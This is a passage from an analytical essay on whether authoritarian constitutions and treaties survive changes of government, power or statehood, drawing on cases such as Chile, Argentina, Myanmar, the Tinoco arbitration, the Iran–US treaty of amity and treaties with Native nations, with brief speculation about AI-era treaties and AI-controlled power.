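| Yes | 54 | 5 (9%) |
| No | 59 | 14 (24%) |

(The paper prints 4% and 12%, which are shares of all 113 transitions.)

The gap depends on very few cases. The paper codes Romania, where a firing squad shot Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989, as not having inherited a dictatorship's constitution, while the later book codes it as having inherited one. Recoding Romania alone changes the rates to 11% and 22%, and the difference is then no longer statistically significant in a simple test. The book also recodes several other cases and still finds that, after allowing for other factors, democracies with inherited constitutions were 25% less likely to punish the dictator.

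Because of the one-year limit, the figures also leave out later arrests and prosecutions. A South Korean court sentenced Chun Doo-hwan to death in 1996, eight years after he left office (he received a pardon the next year), and British police arrested Chile's Augusto Pinochet eight years after he stepped down.

The data also have a selection problem because they cover only countries that became democracies. Albertus and Menaldo argue that Muammar Gaddafi had good reason to distrust offers of safety in 2011. Dictators who thought a guarantee was worthless and fought on are often missing from the sample, so the guarantees in it are probably better than average.

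Money mattered as much as safety to the dictators' allies. In the Albertus and Menaldo book, democracies with inherited constitutions had smaller governments than other democracies, by 1.78 percentage points of GDP. Their social spending was 0.5 points lower, and their taxes on income and profits were 0.6 points lower. These estimates allow for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. Government consumption in the data averages 18.5% of GDP, so the old elite's gain was moderate.

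### Chile's 1980 constitution

Pinochet's regime worked on Chile's constitution for seven years. The junta settled the final text in secret and put it to a vote in September 1980, under a state of emergency and with no organised opposition. The official result was 67% in favour.

The constitution added nine appointed senators to 26 elected ones. The president could not dismiss the heads of the armed forces without permission from a security council on which they sat. The junta had already issued an amnesty in 1978 for most political crimes committed since its 1973 coup.

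The text also set a date for a vote on whether Pinochet should have another eight years as president. He expected to win, but 55% voted against him in October 1988. Elections were due in December 1989, which left the regime a year to adjust the rules.

Most accounts describe the constitutional changes of July 1989 as a compromise with the opposition. Albertus and Menaldo disagree, because the regime controlled the process and gained a good deal from it. The changes halved the next president's term to four years, strengthened the army's control over its own promotions and made laws on the armed forces harder to amend. But they also helped the opposition by removing an article that outlawed Marxist parties and increasing the number of elected senators to 38, which cut the appointed share from 26% to 19%. There was probably some real bargaining, though on the regime's terms.

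The regime also designed an electoral system around the 1988 result. Every district elected two members, and the leading list won both seats only if it got more than twice the votes of the runner-up. If one list got 60% and another got 35%, each won one seat. In 2001 the right won 39.1% of the vote for the lower chamber and 47.5% of the seats.

Chile's centre-left won the presidency in 1989 and 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats, but the nine appointed senators left it in a minority of 22 to 25. Pinochet stayed on as head of the army until 1998, when he became a senator for life. He was also protected by shows of force. In 1990 and again in 1993, while the authorities were looking into army payments to his son, the army put troops on alert or on the streets of Santiago.

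Pinochet's protection failed first abroad, where Chile's constitution had no force. British police arrested him in London in October 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that he had no immunity for torture after December 1988, because by then Britain, Spain and Chile had all joined the United Nations convention against torture, which his own government had ratified. Britain sent him home in 2000 on health grounds, and Chilean courts then lifted his immunity. The courts at first accepted his plea that dementia made him unfit for trial. They reversed their position in 2004, but he died in 2006 without a conviction.

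The 1978 amnesty has never been repealed, but judges avoided applying it when a prisoner's body had not been found. They reasoned that the kidnapping was still going on and had therefore outlasted the period the amnesty covered. Albertus and Menaldo list the fates of 13 senior officials and give four years in prison as the harshest sentence. Their list leaves out Manuel Contreras, the head of Pinochet's secret police, who died in 2015 with sentences totalling more than 500 years.

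In 2005 Congress abolished the appointed and lifetime senators and let the president dismiss military commanders. The right agreed partly because these seats had begun to help the centre-left, whose presidents were now choosing some of the appointed senators and could take lifetime seats themselves when they left office. The electoral system lasted until 2015.

After huge protests in Chile in 2019, 78% of voters voted to have a new constitution written. A left-leaning convention produced a draft, which 62% rejected in September 2022. A council dominated by the right produced another, which 56% rejected in December 2023. The 1980 constitution therefore remains in force, but without most of the provisions that protected Pinochet and his allies. Congress also lowered the threshold for amendments to four sevenths in 2022, so the constitution now survives more because voters disliked the proposed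 replacements than because Pinochet made it hard to change.

In *The Stickiness of 'Bad' Institutions*, Albertus and Menaldo (2020) argue that authoritarian constitutions in Latin America can constrain elected governments long after a dictatorship ends. Their argument describes Chile before 2005 well, but Chile today much less well.

### South Africa, Argentina and Myanmar

South Africa's National Party negotiated its guarantees before the first election in which all adults could vote. The interim constitution of 1993 gave the party a place in government for five years, protected the jobs of white soldiers, police and civil servants, and gave minorities a veto over some local decisions. The parties also agreed on 34 principles for the final constitution. The new Constitutional Court enforced them in 1996 by sending the first draft back for changes.

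The National Party left the government that same year and dissolved in 2005, but the protection of property remained. In 2021 the African National Congress failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed to amend the property clause and allow expropriation without compensation, though a law signed in 2025 allows it in some cases. Albertus and Menaldo blame the negotiated transition for much of the country's inequality, and note that Black citizens earn on average a sixth of what white citizens do. The guarantees probably slowed redistribution, but poor schools, unemployment and corruption would have kept inequality high even without them.

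Argentina's generals had much less to bargain with. They had lost the Falklands War in 1982, and they granted themselves an amnesty weeks before the election of October 1983. The new Congress annulled it that December, and in 1985 a court sentenced two former junta members to life in prison. As anger grew in the army, Congress passed a law in December 1986 that set a 60-day deadline for new charges. Officers rebelled at Easter 1987, and that June a second law shielded most of those who could say they had followed orders. The two laws stopped most prosecutions. President Carlos Menem pardoned the convicted commanders a few years later.

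Those later laws worked for well over a decade. By 2003 the army was no longer a threat, and Congress annulled them. The Supreme Court struck them down in 2005, and courts have since convicted more than a thousand people.

Myanmar's generals had the strongest guarantees. Their 2008 constitution let the army's commander fill a quarter of the seats in parliament and choose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. Amendments needed more than three quarters of the votes, so the army could block them. Albertus and Menaldo report that in early 2016 the outgoing government added an amnesty for generals and moved factories to the defence ministry.

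The Myanmar army's constitutional guarantees were all still in place on 1 February 2021, when it arrested the country's elected leaders. Aung San Suu Kyi's party had just won another landslide, and the army alleged fraud. An army-nominated vice-president used the constitution's emergency clause to hand power to the army's commander. The constitution had protected the generals from the voters, but it could not stop them from overturning an election. Those who gain power under such a deal need guarantees too, because an army that keeps its weapons can take back whatever it has conceded.

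### Was it the law or the power behind it?

A dictator strong enough to impose a constitution may be strong enough to avoid prison without one. The constitution would then reflect his remaining power without adding to it. The figures on punishment and redistribution alone cannot rule this out.

The gap remains after Albertus and Menaldo control for the kind of regime each dictator ran, how long he ruled and how many parties existed. But none of these variables measures how many officers or judges would still obey him after his rule ended. They also find that countries with inherited constitutions have armies about a third larger, and treat this as one way the constitution protects former rulers. A large army could just as easily explain both why the dictator was able to impose the constitution and why nobody dared to prosecute him.

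They then tried to isolate the effect of the constitution with instrumental variables, which are factors that make an inherited constitution more likely but do not affect the dictator's fate in any other way. They chose the age of the state and whether the dictatorship had an effective legislature. The estimated effect remained. But an effective legislature full of a dictator's allies might well protect him directly, and their statistical check cannot detect a flaw that both factors share.

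They also cite weak leaders who escaped punishment under inherited constitutions, such as Indonesia's B. J. Habibie. But Habibie freed political prisoners and called free elections, so few people wanted to punish him.

Their own book contains some of the best evidence for the importance of personal power. Albertus and Menaldo find that an inherited constitution's yearly chance of amendment or annulment rises by 156% once the former dictator is dead. The amendment threshold is the same the day after the funeral, so a text that worked by itself should not depend on whether its author is alive. (Time alone might explain part of this, although the model tries to allow for it.)

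Argentina is a cleaner comparison because the same army benefited from two sets of laws. The generals' 1983 amnesty was valid when they issued it but lasted less than three months. An elected Congress that owed the army nothing passed the laws of 1986 and 1987, yet these held for as long as officers seemed able to rebel.

Still, the law sometimes helped those who were losing power. Chile's appointed senators blocked bills through ordinary votes, without needing troops on the streets, and the electoral system kept helping the right for nine years after Pinochet's death. South Africa's property clause outlasted the party that had demanded it. In both countries, the rules helped people who still had money, votes or seats keep their influence. People with no leverage left after the transition would be closer to Argentina's generals in 1983, who had a valid law but could not make others respect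 it.

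## Are new governments and new states bound by old treaties?

A new government inherits the treaties of the government it replaces, however it came to power. Whether a new state inherits its predecessor's treaties depends on how it was formed and what other states will accept. Revolutionary governments have often rejected these rules in principle, then kept the treaties that suited them and bargained over the rest. But unlike the guarantees that Chile's and Argentina's generals wrote for themselves, a treaty has at least one party outside the country where power changed hands, and that party can keep demanding that the treaty be honored.

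### A coup in Costa Rica

The best-known ruling on the subject is the Tinoco arbitration, officially *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923). In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the army to overthrow the president. He won an election by about 61,000 votes to 259, introduced a new constitution and governed until August 1919, when he left for Europe. The restored government then annulled every contract Tinoco's government had made with private parties. Britain objected on behalf of an oil company with the right to explore half the country and the Royal Bank of Canada, which held 998,000 colones in banknotes from the Tinoco period.

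The two countries asked William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States, to decide. Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's government had violated the constitution of 1871 and that Britain had never recognised that government. Taft held that the deciding question was whether Tinoco had really controlled the country, with the people's acquiescence and no rival government. He reasoned that every revolution breaks the old constitution, so if new governments had to comply with it, no revolution could produce a government. Twenty governments had recognised Tinoco's. Others had refused because they objected to how he took power, so their refusal was weak evidence that he lacked control.

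In Dosso, Pakistan's Supreme Court used a similar test of effective control to hold that a successful coup can end a country's constitution. Under international law, however, taking control makes the new rulers answerable for what the state has already promised.

Britain won on the principle but did not recover most of the money. The oil concession failed because Tinoco's own constitution required both chambers of congress to approve tax exemptions together, and only one had voted. The bank had paid out $200,000 knowing that it was for the personal use of Tinoco and his brother, so it could not charge the debt to the state. The bank got only a $100,000 mortgage on the brother's estates.

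The case concerned contracts and debts, but Taft relied on a broader principle that legal textbooks already applied to treaties.

### How can a new government get out?

A new government can leave a treaty only in the ways that were open to the old one. The easiest is to use a withdrawal clause, because the government needs no reason and only has to wait out the notice period. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must normally leave the whole treaty, not just the articles it dislikes, and leaving does not cancel rights that the treaty has already created. Breaking off diplomatic relations does not generally end a treaty.

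Drafters can make leaving a treaty less attractive by making some obligations continue after withdrawal. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, covers existing investments for twenty years after a state leaves. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* discusses how this provision relates to the plea of fundamental change, which it notes states may use only in exceptional circumstances.

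A state may stop taking part in a treaty even if the treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides several rivers between India and Pakistan, neither country can leave without the other's agreement. In 2025 India announced that it was keeping the treaty "in abeyance", the phrase Pakistan's generals had used about the country's constitution in 1977. India also asked a neutral expert to suspend a case under the treaty. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin* (2026), the expert continued the case with only Pakistan taking part and expected to give a final decision around January 2027.

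Leaving a treaty by citing a fundamental change of circumstances is much harder. Besides setting the conditions described at the start, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using this argument against a treaty that establishes a boundary, or when the change results from the state's own breach of an obligation to the other parties. The second exclusion could matter for a treaty limiting AI development, because a state that secretly broke the limits and gained a decisive lead could not lawfully cite that lead as its reason for leaving.

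The state must also notify the other parties, give reasons and normally wait at least three months. If another party objects, they must all seek a peaceful settlement. After a year, any of them can start conciliation, which leads to a non-binding report.

International courts have nearly always rejected the argument that changed circumstances release a state from a treaty. In the early 1970s Iceland tried to get out of a promise to let the International Court of Justice settle its fishing disputes with Britain. The court held in 1973 that changes in fishing techniques did not release Iceland, because they had not transformed what it had promised to do.

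In 1977, communist Hungary signed a treaty with Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and announced in 1992 that it was ending the treaty, arguing in part that both countries had abandoned communism. The International Court of Justice rejected that argument in 1997 because the political changes were not closely enough connected to the treaty's purpose. Hungary still never built its dam at Nagymaros.

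One of the few successes came in 1998, when the European Court of Justice upheld the European Community's decision to suspend trade concessions to Yugoslavia as the country collapsed into war. The judges asked only whether the decision was obviously mistaken, which is an easier test to pass.

### What happens when the state itself changes?

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not settle questions of state succession. Governments negotiated a separate agreement on these, the *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties* (1978). The table compares the 1978 convention's rules with what states have done, mostly as described in *State Succession in Treaties* (Zimmermann and Devaney, 2019).

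| Change | Rule in the 1978 convention | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Territory passes to another state | The new ruler's treaties replace the old ones | Well settled; Hong Kong in 1997 is an example |
| A colony becomes independent | The new state starts with a clean slate but may join its former ruler's multilateral treaties | Mostly followed |
| Two states merge | Each one's treaties continue in its former territory | Yemen in 1990 is the only case |
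| One state absorbs another | No specific rule | East Germany's treaties generally lapsed in 1990 |
| A state breaks up completely | Its treaties bind every successor | Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia broadly fit |
| Part of a state breaks away | Its treaties bind both parts | The remaining state stays bound; practice varies for the new one |

The clean slate protects former colonies from promises that their rulers made without asking them. It also lets them keep old treaties, and many did. Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania, offered to apply all its bilateral treaties for two years after independence in 1961, if the other side did the same, while it decided which ones it wanted. Keith (1967), in *Succession to Bilateral Treaties by Seceding States*, challenged the usual view that new states start free of bilateral treaties, citing examples such as air services, extradition and taxation.

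The 1978 convention took eighteen years to enter into force, and the Dutch Treaty Database lists only 23 parties, none of them a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Eleven of the 23 emerged from Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia or the Soviet Union. Zimmermann and Devaney think one main reason so few states have joined is that the text favours former colonies. By default the convention covers only successions after it entered into force, so it did not cover decolonisation or the break-ups of the early 1990s. The rules in the table are therefore mostly a guide to what states might do, and governments usually settle the details case by case.

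Boundaries are the main exception. When a state disappears, its successor keeps the borders set by the predecessor's treaties, even if every other treaty lapses. The same generally applies to rights attached to particular land, such as the use of a river, although the convention excludes foreign military bases. Nearly all states have an interest in this rule because they all have borders, but a state can still break it. Russia confirmed its border with Ukraine in a 2003 treaty and annexed Crimea in 2014.

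### Russia in 1917, China in 1949 and Russia in 1991

The Bolsheviks openly broke the rule that a new government is bound by its predecessor's treaties. Within a day of taking power in November 1917, they declared the tsar's secret treaties void, and they soon began publishing them. In March 1918, a month after repudiating the state's debts, they made a separate peace with Germany, although Russia had promised its allies in 1914 that it would not. At a conference in Genoa in 1922, Soviet delegates defended all this by citing the French revolutionaries of 1792, who had declared that the treaties of tyrants do not bind the people.

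Yet the Bolsheviks kept some of the tsar's treaties. In 1918 they confirmed the Geneva conventions on the treatment of wounded soldiers. In 1925 they agreed that the Treaty of Portsmouth was still in force, although it had ceded the southern half of the island of Sakhalin to Japan after the tsar lost a war in 1905. Japanese troops were occupying the northern half, and Japan agreed to withdraw them. The French bondholders had no such leverage, and they waited until the 1990s for a small payment.

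China's communists stated in Article 55 of their Common Programme of September 1949 that the new government would examine the previous government's treaties and recognise, cancel, revise or renegotiate each one. In 1952 the new government accepted the 1925 protocol against chemical and biological weapons, which an earlier Chinese government had joined.

China's new Communist government considered the treaties under which Britain held Hong Kong to be unequal and not binding. But it left the colony alone for decades, probably because Hong Kong was a valuable link to foreign trade. Britain handed Hong Kong back in 1997, when its 99-year lease on most of the territory ran out. So a treaty can affect what a government does even when that government denies its legal force.

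China also shows how hard it can be to apply the rule when two governments claim the same state. The defeated nationalists moved to Taiwan and kept China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. In 1950 they withdrew China from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main world trade treaty. Beijing later said they had no right to do so and asked to resume China's place. The other members made it negotiate its entry, and China joined the agreement's successor, the World Trade Organization, in 2001.

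Russia behaved very differently after the Soviet Union broke up. In December 1991 President Boris Yeltsin told the United Nations that Russia was continuing the Soviet Union's membership, including its permanent seat on the Security Council. The following month Russia announced that it would continue to carry out Soviet treaties. The seat gave Russia a strong incentive to accept the Soviet Union's obligations too.

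In 1992 Serbia and Montenegro also claimed to be the continuation of Yugoslavia, but the other former republics objected and the United Nations rejected the claim. They had to join as a new member in 2000. Russia's claim had a better factual basis, because Russia had most of the Soviet Union's territory and about half its people. It also suited the other powers, which wanted one government to be responsible for the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Whether a state counts as the old one or a new one therefore depends partly on what other states find convenient.

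Whether the other Soviet republics were bound by Soviet treaties was less certain. The Baltic states denied that they were successors because they regarded Soviet rule as an illegal occupation. Williams (1994), in *The Treaty Obligations of the Successor States of the Former Soviet Union*, found that the United States insisted that the states emerging from all three communist break-ups were bound by the old treaties. Yet the United States' own list of treaties in force had no entries for Bosnia, Macedonia, or Serbia and Montenegro. For strategic nuclear weapons, the United States relied on an express commitment instead of the general rule. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took on Soviet obligations in a protocol signed in Lisbon in 1992.

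### The treaty of amity between Iran and the United States

In 1955 Iran, then ruled by the shah, signed a treaty of friendship and trade with the United States. It took effect in 1957, and either country could end it on one year's notice. The revolution of 1979 replaced the shah with an Islamic republic whose leaders regarded the United States as an enemy, but neither country gave notice at the time.

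The United States was the first to use the treaty in court. After militants seized its embassy in Tehran and took hostages in November 1979, it sued Iran at the International Court of Justice, relying partly on the treaty. Iran refused to take part. In May 1980 the court ruled that the treaty still applied and that Iran had violated it. Iran did not comply with the ruling, and freed the hostages in January 1981 under a separate deal brokered by Algeria.

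Iran then brought its own cases against the United States under the treaty. In 1992 it sued over American attacks on its oil platforms during the Iran–Iraq war. The court held in 2003 that the treaty's security exception did not justify the attacks, but that they had not breached the treaty's protection of trade, so Iran received nothing. In 2016 Iran sued over American laws that let victims of attacks blamed on Iran collect damages from frozen Iranian assets. It sued again in 2018 after the United States reimposed nuclear sanctions. On 3 October that year, the court ordered the United States to exempt humanitarian goods from the sanctions, and that same day the United States gave notice that it was ending the treaty.

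The treaty ended a year later, but the lawsuits continued. In *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity* (2021), the International Court of Justice decided that it could hear the sanctions case. In *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), the court found that the United States had violated the treaty while the treaty was in force. It gave the two countries 24 months to agree on compensation, after which either could ask the court to set the amount. But it refused to rule on the largest claim, for about $1.8 billion belonging to Iran's central bank. The treaty protected companies, and the court decided that the bank did not qualify as one because its investments were not commercial activity.

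The treaty kept its legal force for forty years after the revolution, but it mainly gave each government a way to take the other to court. It did not free the hostages, protect the oil platforms or keep trade open. Both governments could easily keep it while it barely constrained them, and the United States left as soon as it led to a court order against a major policy. Treaties that have quietly survived a revolution may therefore be less secure than their age suggests, because many have never seriously constrained a new ruler.

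### What if the new ruler is not a state?

All these rules assume that a government controls a territory and represents a state. They could still apply if a company's managers, or an AI system, took over an existing government. Taft's test was whether Tinoco controlled Costa Rica, regardless of whether he was entitled to, so the state would presumably stay bound whoever ran the government. No arbitrator has had to decide whether an administration run by an AI system counts as a government.

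A bigger gap is that the rules do not cover power held outside any state. Suppose a company controlled the most capable AI systems from data centres in several countries, and governments could no longer make it do anything. Neither set of inheritance rules would apply to the company, because it would not have replaced a government or taken over a territory.

International law can extend treaties to bodies that are not states, but it has done so mainly for organisations that states create. Negotiators adopted the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* in 1986, but its 44 parties still include fewer than the 35 states it needs to enter into force. Companies already have rights under investment treaties and can often sue governments directly. Their duties generally come from national law, and so depend on a government that can enforce it.

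A treaty needs at least two parties, so if one state absorbed all the others and became a world government, it would have no other state to make or keep treaties with. It would have to put any promises it wanted to keep to the people of the former states into its own constitution or laws, which it could change alone.

Companies have ruled territory and made treaties before. The British East India Company signed treaties with many Indian princes while it governed much of the subcontinent under a royal charter. When the British Crown took over in 1858, Parliament made those treaties binding on the Crown. In 1947, the act of Parliament that gave India and Pakistan independence also ended the Crown's treaties with the princes. Hyderabad, the most populous princely state, tried to stay independent and appealed to the UN Security Council in August 1948, but the Indian army took it over the following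 month.

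## How often do states abandon treaties when governments or the balance of power change?

States keep most of their treaties through changes of government, but they break military alliances fairly often. A shift in the balance of power seems to endanger an alliance at least as much as a change of regime. States have behaved worst towards much weaker parties that had no outside backer.

The United Nations' online treaty collection held more than 55,000 items by the end of 2019, and Armitage (2021), in *Treaties in Danger?*, judges that the vast majority of treaties are secure. But many treaties cover routine matters that new governments have little reason to reopen, so the figures on alliances are a better guide to what states do when a promise becomes burdensome to keep.

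### What ends an alliance?

Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, traced 304 two-country alliances that states formed between 1816 and 1989.

| How the alliance ended | Alliances | Average length in years |
|---|---|---|
| A member broke it or left early | 105 | 8.8 |
| The members renegotiated its main obligations | 75 | 14.3 |
| It expired on schedule | 47 | 7.9 |
| A member lost its independence | 33 | 11.2 |
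| Still in force in 2001, or replaced on the same terms | 44 | – |

The 105 broken alliances amount to roughly 2.7% a year, a little below the rate at which constitutions end. The alliances that expired on schedule lasted the shortest time, so a short alliance doesn't mean that an ally was unreliable.

Leeds and Savun compared conditions in each year of an alliance with conditions on the day it was signed. They counted a change in power if either member's share of the world's military and industrial strength had changed by more than 10%. They counted a change in political institutions if either member's score on Polity's democracy or autocracy scale had changed by at least two points. The percentages below are calculated from their coefficients.

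| Change | Yearly risk that a member breaks the alliance | Yearly chance of renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Either member's power | +154% | No clear effect |
| Either member's political institutions | +76% | No clear effect |
| A new alliance with an outside state | +119% | +520% |
| Less threat from outside | No clear effect | +67% (weak evidence) |

If an alliance starts with a 2% yearly risk of being broken, a change in power raises the risk to about 5%, a change in institutions raises it to 3.5%, and both together raise it to about 9%. The difference between the effects of power and institutions is within the margin of error. The figures for new alliances are also hard to interpret, because a state may look for a new partner after it has decided to drop the old one.

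A 10% change in a country's share of world power is small, and the result held at thresholds from 5% to 30%, so ordinary shifts in power seem to be enough to put an alliance at risk. We can't infer from the study what would happen if one side became ten times stronger than the other within a few years, as it might during the transition to transformative AI.

Some alliances were much safer than others. The risk of a break was 55% lower for each member that was a democracy and 62% lower if the agreement also covered other matters, such as trade. It was 59% lower if a major power had allied with a minor one, perhaps because the major power was getting something else in return, such as political support. To the researchers' surprise, alliances that required close military coordination in peacetime were more likely to break. (Syria and Libya agreed on complete military integration in 1980 and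 soon fell out over how to do it.)

An alliance can also last for decades without anyone testing it. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) examines alliance commitments between 1816 and 1944 and finds that states honoured them in wartime about 75% of the time. Changes in a state's power and in how it makes policy again strongly predicted whether it would break its commitments.

### Does a new leader matter?

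A new leader can abandon a treaty without any change of regime. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) examines two-country alliances between 1919 and 2001. In its data, autocracies were more likely to break an alliance early after a leader came to power with the support of different social groups from their predecessor, but democracies were not.

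Trade shows a similar pattern. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) find that a new leader in an autocracy greatly increases the risk of a dispute at the World Trade Organization, while a new leader in a democracy does not increase it and may reduce it. A democratic leader usually has to work with a legislature, courts and officials who stay in place after an election. An autocrat's promise depends more on the interests of his or her supporters, so it is less likely to survive a change of leader.

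### Do more formal treaties last longer?

In American law, a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, while an executive agreement, the other main kind of binding international agreement, needs only ordinary legislation or, on some subjects, the president's approval alone. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, followed 7,966 agreements of both kinds between 1982 and 2012. For a typical agreement, the estimated chance of lapsing within that period was 15% for a treaty and 50% for an executive agreement. Nyarko's explanation is that a president who accepts the trouble of a Senate vote shows other countries that the promise is serious.

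But an agreement counts as having lapsed whenever it drops off the State Department's list, even if it ended on the planned date. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that many executive agreements are short by design. The United States made four successive agreements to sell surplus farm products, such as cotton, to Taiwan in the 1950s and 1960s, adjusting the terms each time. Cooperation continued throughout, but Nyarko's method would record a series of failures.

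This objection seems right and probably explains much of the gap. Nyarko's typical agreement is also a defence agreement with Mexico. Only 1% of defence agreements are treaties, so the 15% relies heavily on the statistical model. Leeds and Savun separated broken alliances from expired ones and found that formally ratified alliances were no less likely to be broken than informal ones.

### Renegotiation

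Governments can also agree to amend a treaty rather than keep it unchanged or leave it. They have amended about a quarter (77 of 310) of the trade agreements signed between 2000 and 2017, and the first amendment came after about seven years on average. Of the 147 amendments, 92 opened trade further or covered new subjects, 46 were administrative, and only four reduced the parties' commitments. Countries were quicker to amend an agreement if their votes at the United Nations had become more alike since they signed it.

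Military alliances fared worse. In about half of the 75 renegotiations that Leeds and Savun counted, the members weakened their obligations. Counting every renegotiated treaty as surviving would therefore overstate how often particular promises last.

Renegotiation can also keep an agreement going when power shifts gradually. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to grow, so they agreed on a limited term. Koremenos reports that they reset the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39% to 31%. This worked because Brazil still needed the other exporters, and a country that no longer needs anyone else has much less reason to renegotiate.

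### Leaving international organisations

Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019) counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organisations since 1945, or roughly three a year. States tended to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members or when an important member had already left. Having a nationalist government did not explain the overall pattern. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) cites the same study as finding that democracies leave more often than autocracies, the reverse of the pattern for alliances. One reason may be that leaving an organisation rarely exposes a country to attack, so a new president can do it with little risk.

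Withdrawals can also come in clusters. Huikuri and Shim count 176 cases between 1995 and 2021 in which one state ended a two-country investment treaty, and India, Ecuador and Indonesia accounted for 121 of them. Investors' claims under these treaties sometimes ran to billions of dollars, and some governments withdrew after learning what the treaties could cost them.

The United States has recently left far more organisations than usual. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate change and the World Health Organization, and both exits took effect a year later. In July 2025 his government announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of 2026. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies, including the UN's framework convention on climate change. The Senate had approved that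 convention as a treaty in 1992, but Trump decided to leave it without asking the Senate.

Other governments left organisations too. Argentina announced its departure from the World Health Organization two weeks after the American order. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, where soldiers had seized power between 2020 and 2023, left the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025 and announced their withdrawal from the International Criminal Court that September. Hungary had given the court notice of its own withdrawal in June.

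The American exits followed an election, without a change of regime or a sudden change in the country's power. They suggest that a new leader can matter a great deal in a democracy when the president can act alone. They are also fairly easy to reverse. The Paris Agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice, so Trump's first exit took effect only in November 2020. President Biden rejoined after the country had been out for just 107 days. By 2025 the three-year bar had expired, so the second exit needed only the year's notice.

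### Do states only promise what they already mean to do?

High rates of compliance can be misleading because states choose which treaties to sign. Suppose 20 states discuss banning a weapon, and the only ones that sign are the ten with no plans to build it. All ten will comply, but the treaty will not have changed their behaviour. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* notes that leaders who go to the trouble of forming an alliance probably expect to honour it. If so, violations should occur mainly when something has changed since the signing or when breaking the promise has few bad consequences for them.

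Where breaking a treaty has few consequences, states may also sign without intending to comply. *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2012) found that autocracies that joined the UN convention against torture had tortured more beforehand than those that stayed out. Joining had at best a small effect on their behavior. Autocrats who joined human rights treaties also stayed in office longer than those who did not.

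In both situations, the treaty may survive for decades without constraining anyone. A better test is whether the stronger side keeps a promise it made when it needed something, once it has good reason not to.

### Treaties with Native nations

The United States ratified about 370 treaties with Native nations between 1778 and 1871. It made the first while fighting Britain, when it wanted the Delaware to let American troops cross their land. After the War of 1812, the nations east of the Mississippi could no longer rely on British support, and settlers soon greatly outnumbered them. The government used later treaties mostly to acquire land, often by threatening the nations that signed them.

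Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations in 1871 but left the existing ones in force. That same year the Supreme Court held that a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty with a Native nation. American courts apply the same rule to treaties with foreign countries, but a foreign country can retaliate.

An 1867 treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche, which the Apache joined, required the signatures of three quarters of the adult men before the US government could take more of their reservation. In 1900 Congress opened the land to settlers even though there were not enough valid signatures. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued, and in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break the treaty and that judges would not question Congress's motives.

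Courts later awarded money for some broken treaties. An 1868 treaty reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux, but Congress took the hills in 1877 after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million, including interest. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

*McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) revived a treaty promise more directly. The government had forced the Creek Nation out of Alabama and Georgia, and treaties of the 1830s promised it a permanent home in what is now Oklahoma. Congress later broke up the Creeks' communal land into private plots, and Oklahoma governed the area as its own for a century. Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man whom the state had convicted of sexual crimes, argued that the land was still a reservation, where only federal or tribal courts could try him. The Supreme Court agreed, five to four, because Congress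 had never passed a law ending the reservation.

The ruling covered about three million acres, including most of Tulsa, and Oklahoma's courts soon applied its reasoning to the reservations of several neighbouring nations. But it concerned criminal jurisdiction and did not affect private land titles. In 2022, after one justice had been replaced, the Supreme Court ruled by another five-to-four vote that the state could also prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. Congress could still end the reservation with an ordinary law.

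The Creek treaties regained some force because their text was still valid, the courts were independent and the Creek Nation still had a government to defend them. Congress had also never clearly broken this promise, though it had broken many others.

### The Treaty of Waitangi

Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs in New Zealand in 1840, when perhaps 80,000 Māori and 2,000 settlers lived there. The English text gave Britain sovereignty and guaranteed Māori their lands. The Māori text, which most of the chiefs signed, gave Britain only a right of governorship and left Māori with full chiefly authority. By 1858 settlers slightly outnumbered Māori, and war over land followed. In 1877 a New Zealand judge called the treaty "a simple nullity". By 1939 Māori held about 9% of the North Island and 1% of the South Island.

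Parliament began to revive the treaty in 1975, when, after years of Māori protest, it set up the Waitangi Tribunal to hear complaints about new breaches. In 1985 it allowed the tribunal to hear complaints dating back to 1840. The tribunal can usually only make recommendations, but governments have since negotiated settlements worth more than NZ$2 billion, apologized, and returned some land. The settlements are worth a small fraction of what Māori lost. In 1987 the Court of Appeal also stopped the government from transferring public land to state companies without protecting Māori claims, because a recent statute required the government to respect the treaty's principles.

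Māori have a substantial share of the vote, which many of the weaker parties to old treaties lacked. They are now more than a sixth of the population and have had their own seats in Parliament since 1867. In 2024 a small governing party introduced a bill to redefine the treaty's principles. Tens of thousands of people marched against it, and Parliament rejected it in April 2025 by 112 votes to 11.

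### Hong Kong and Ukraine

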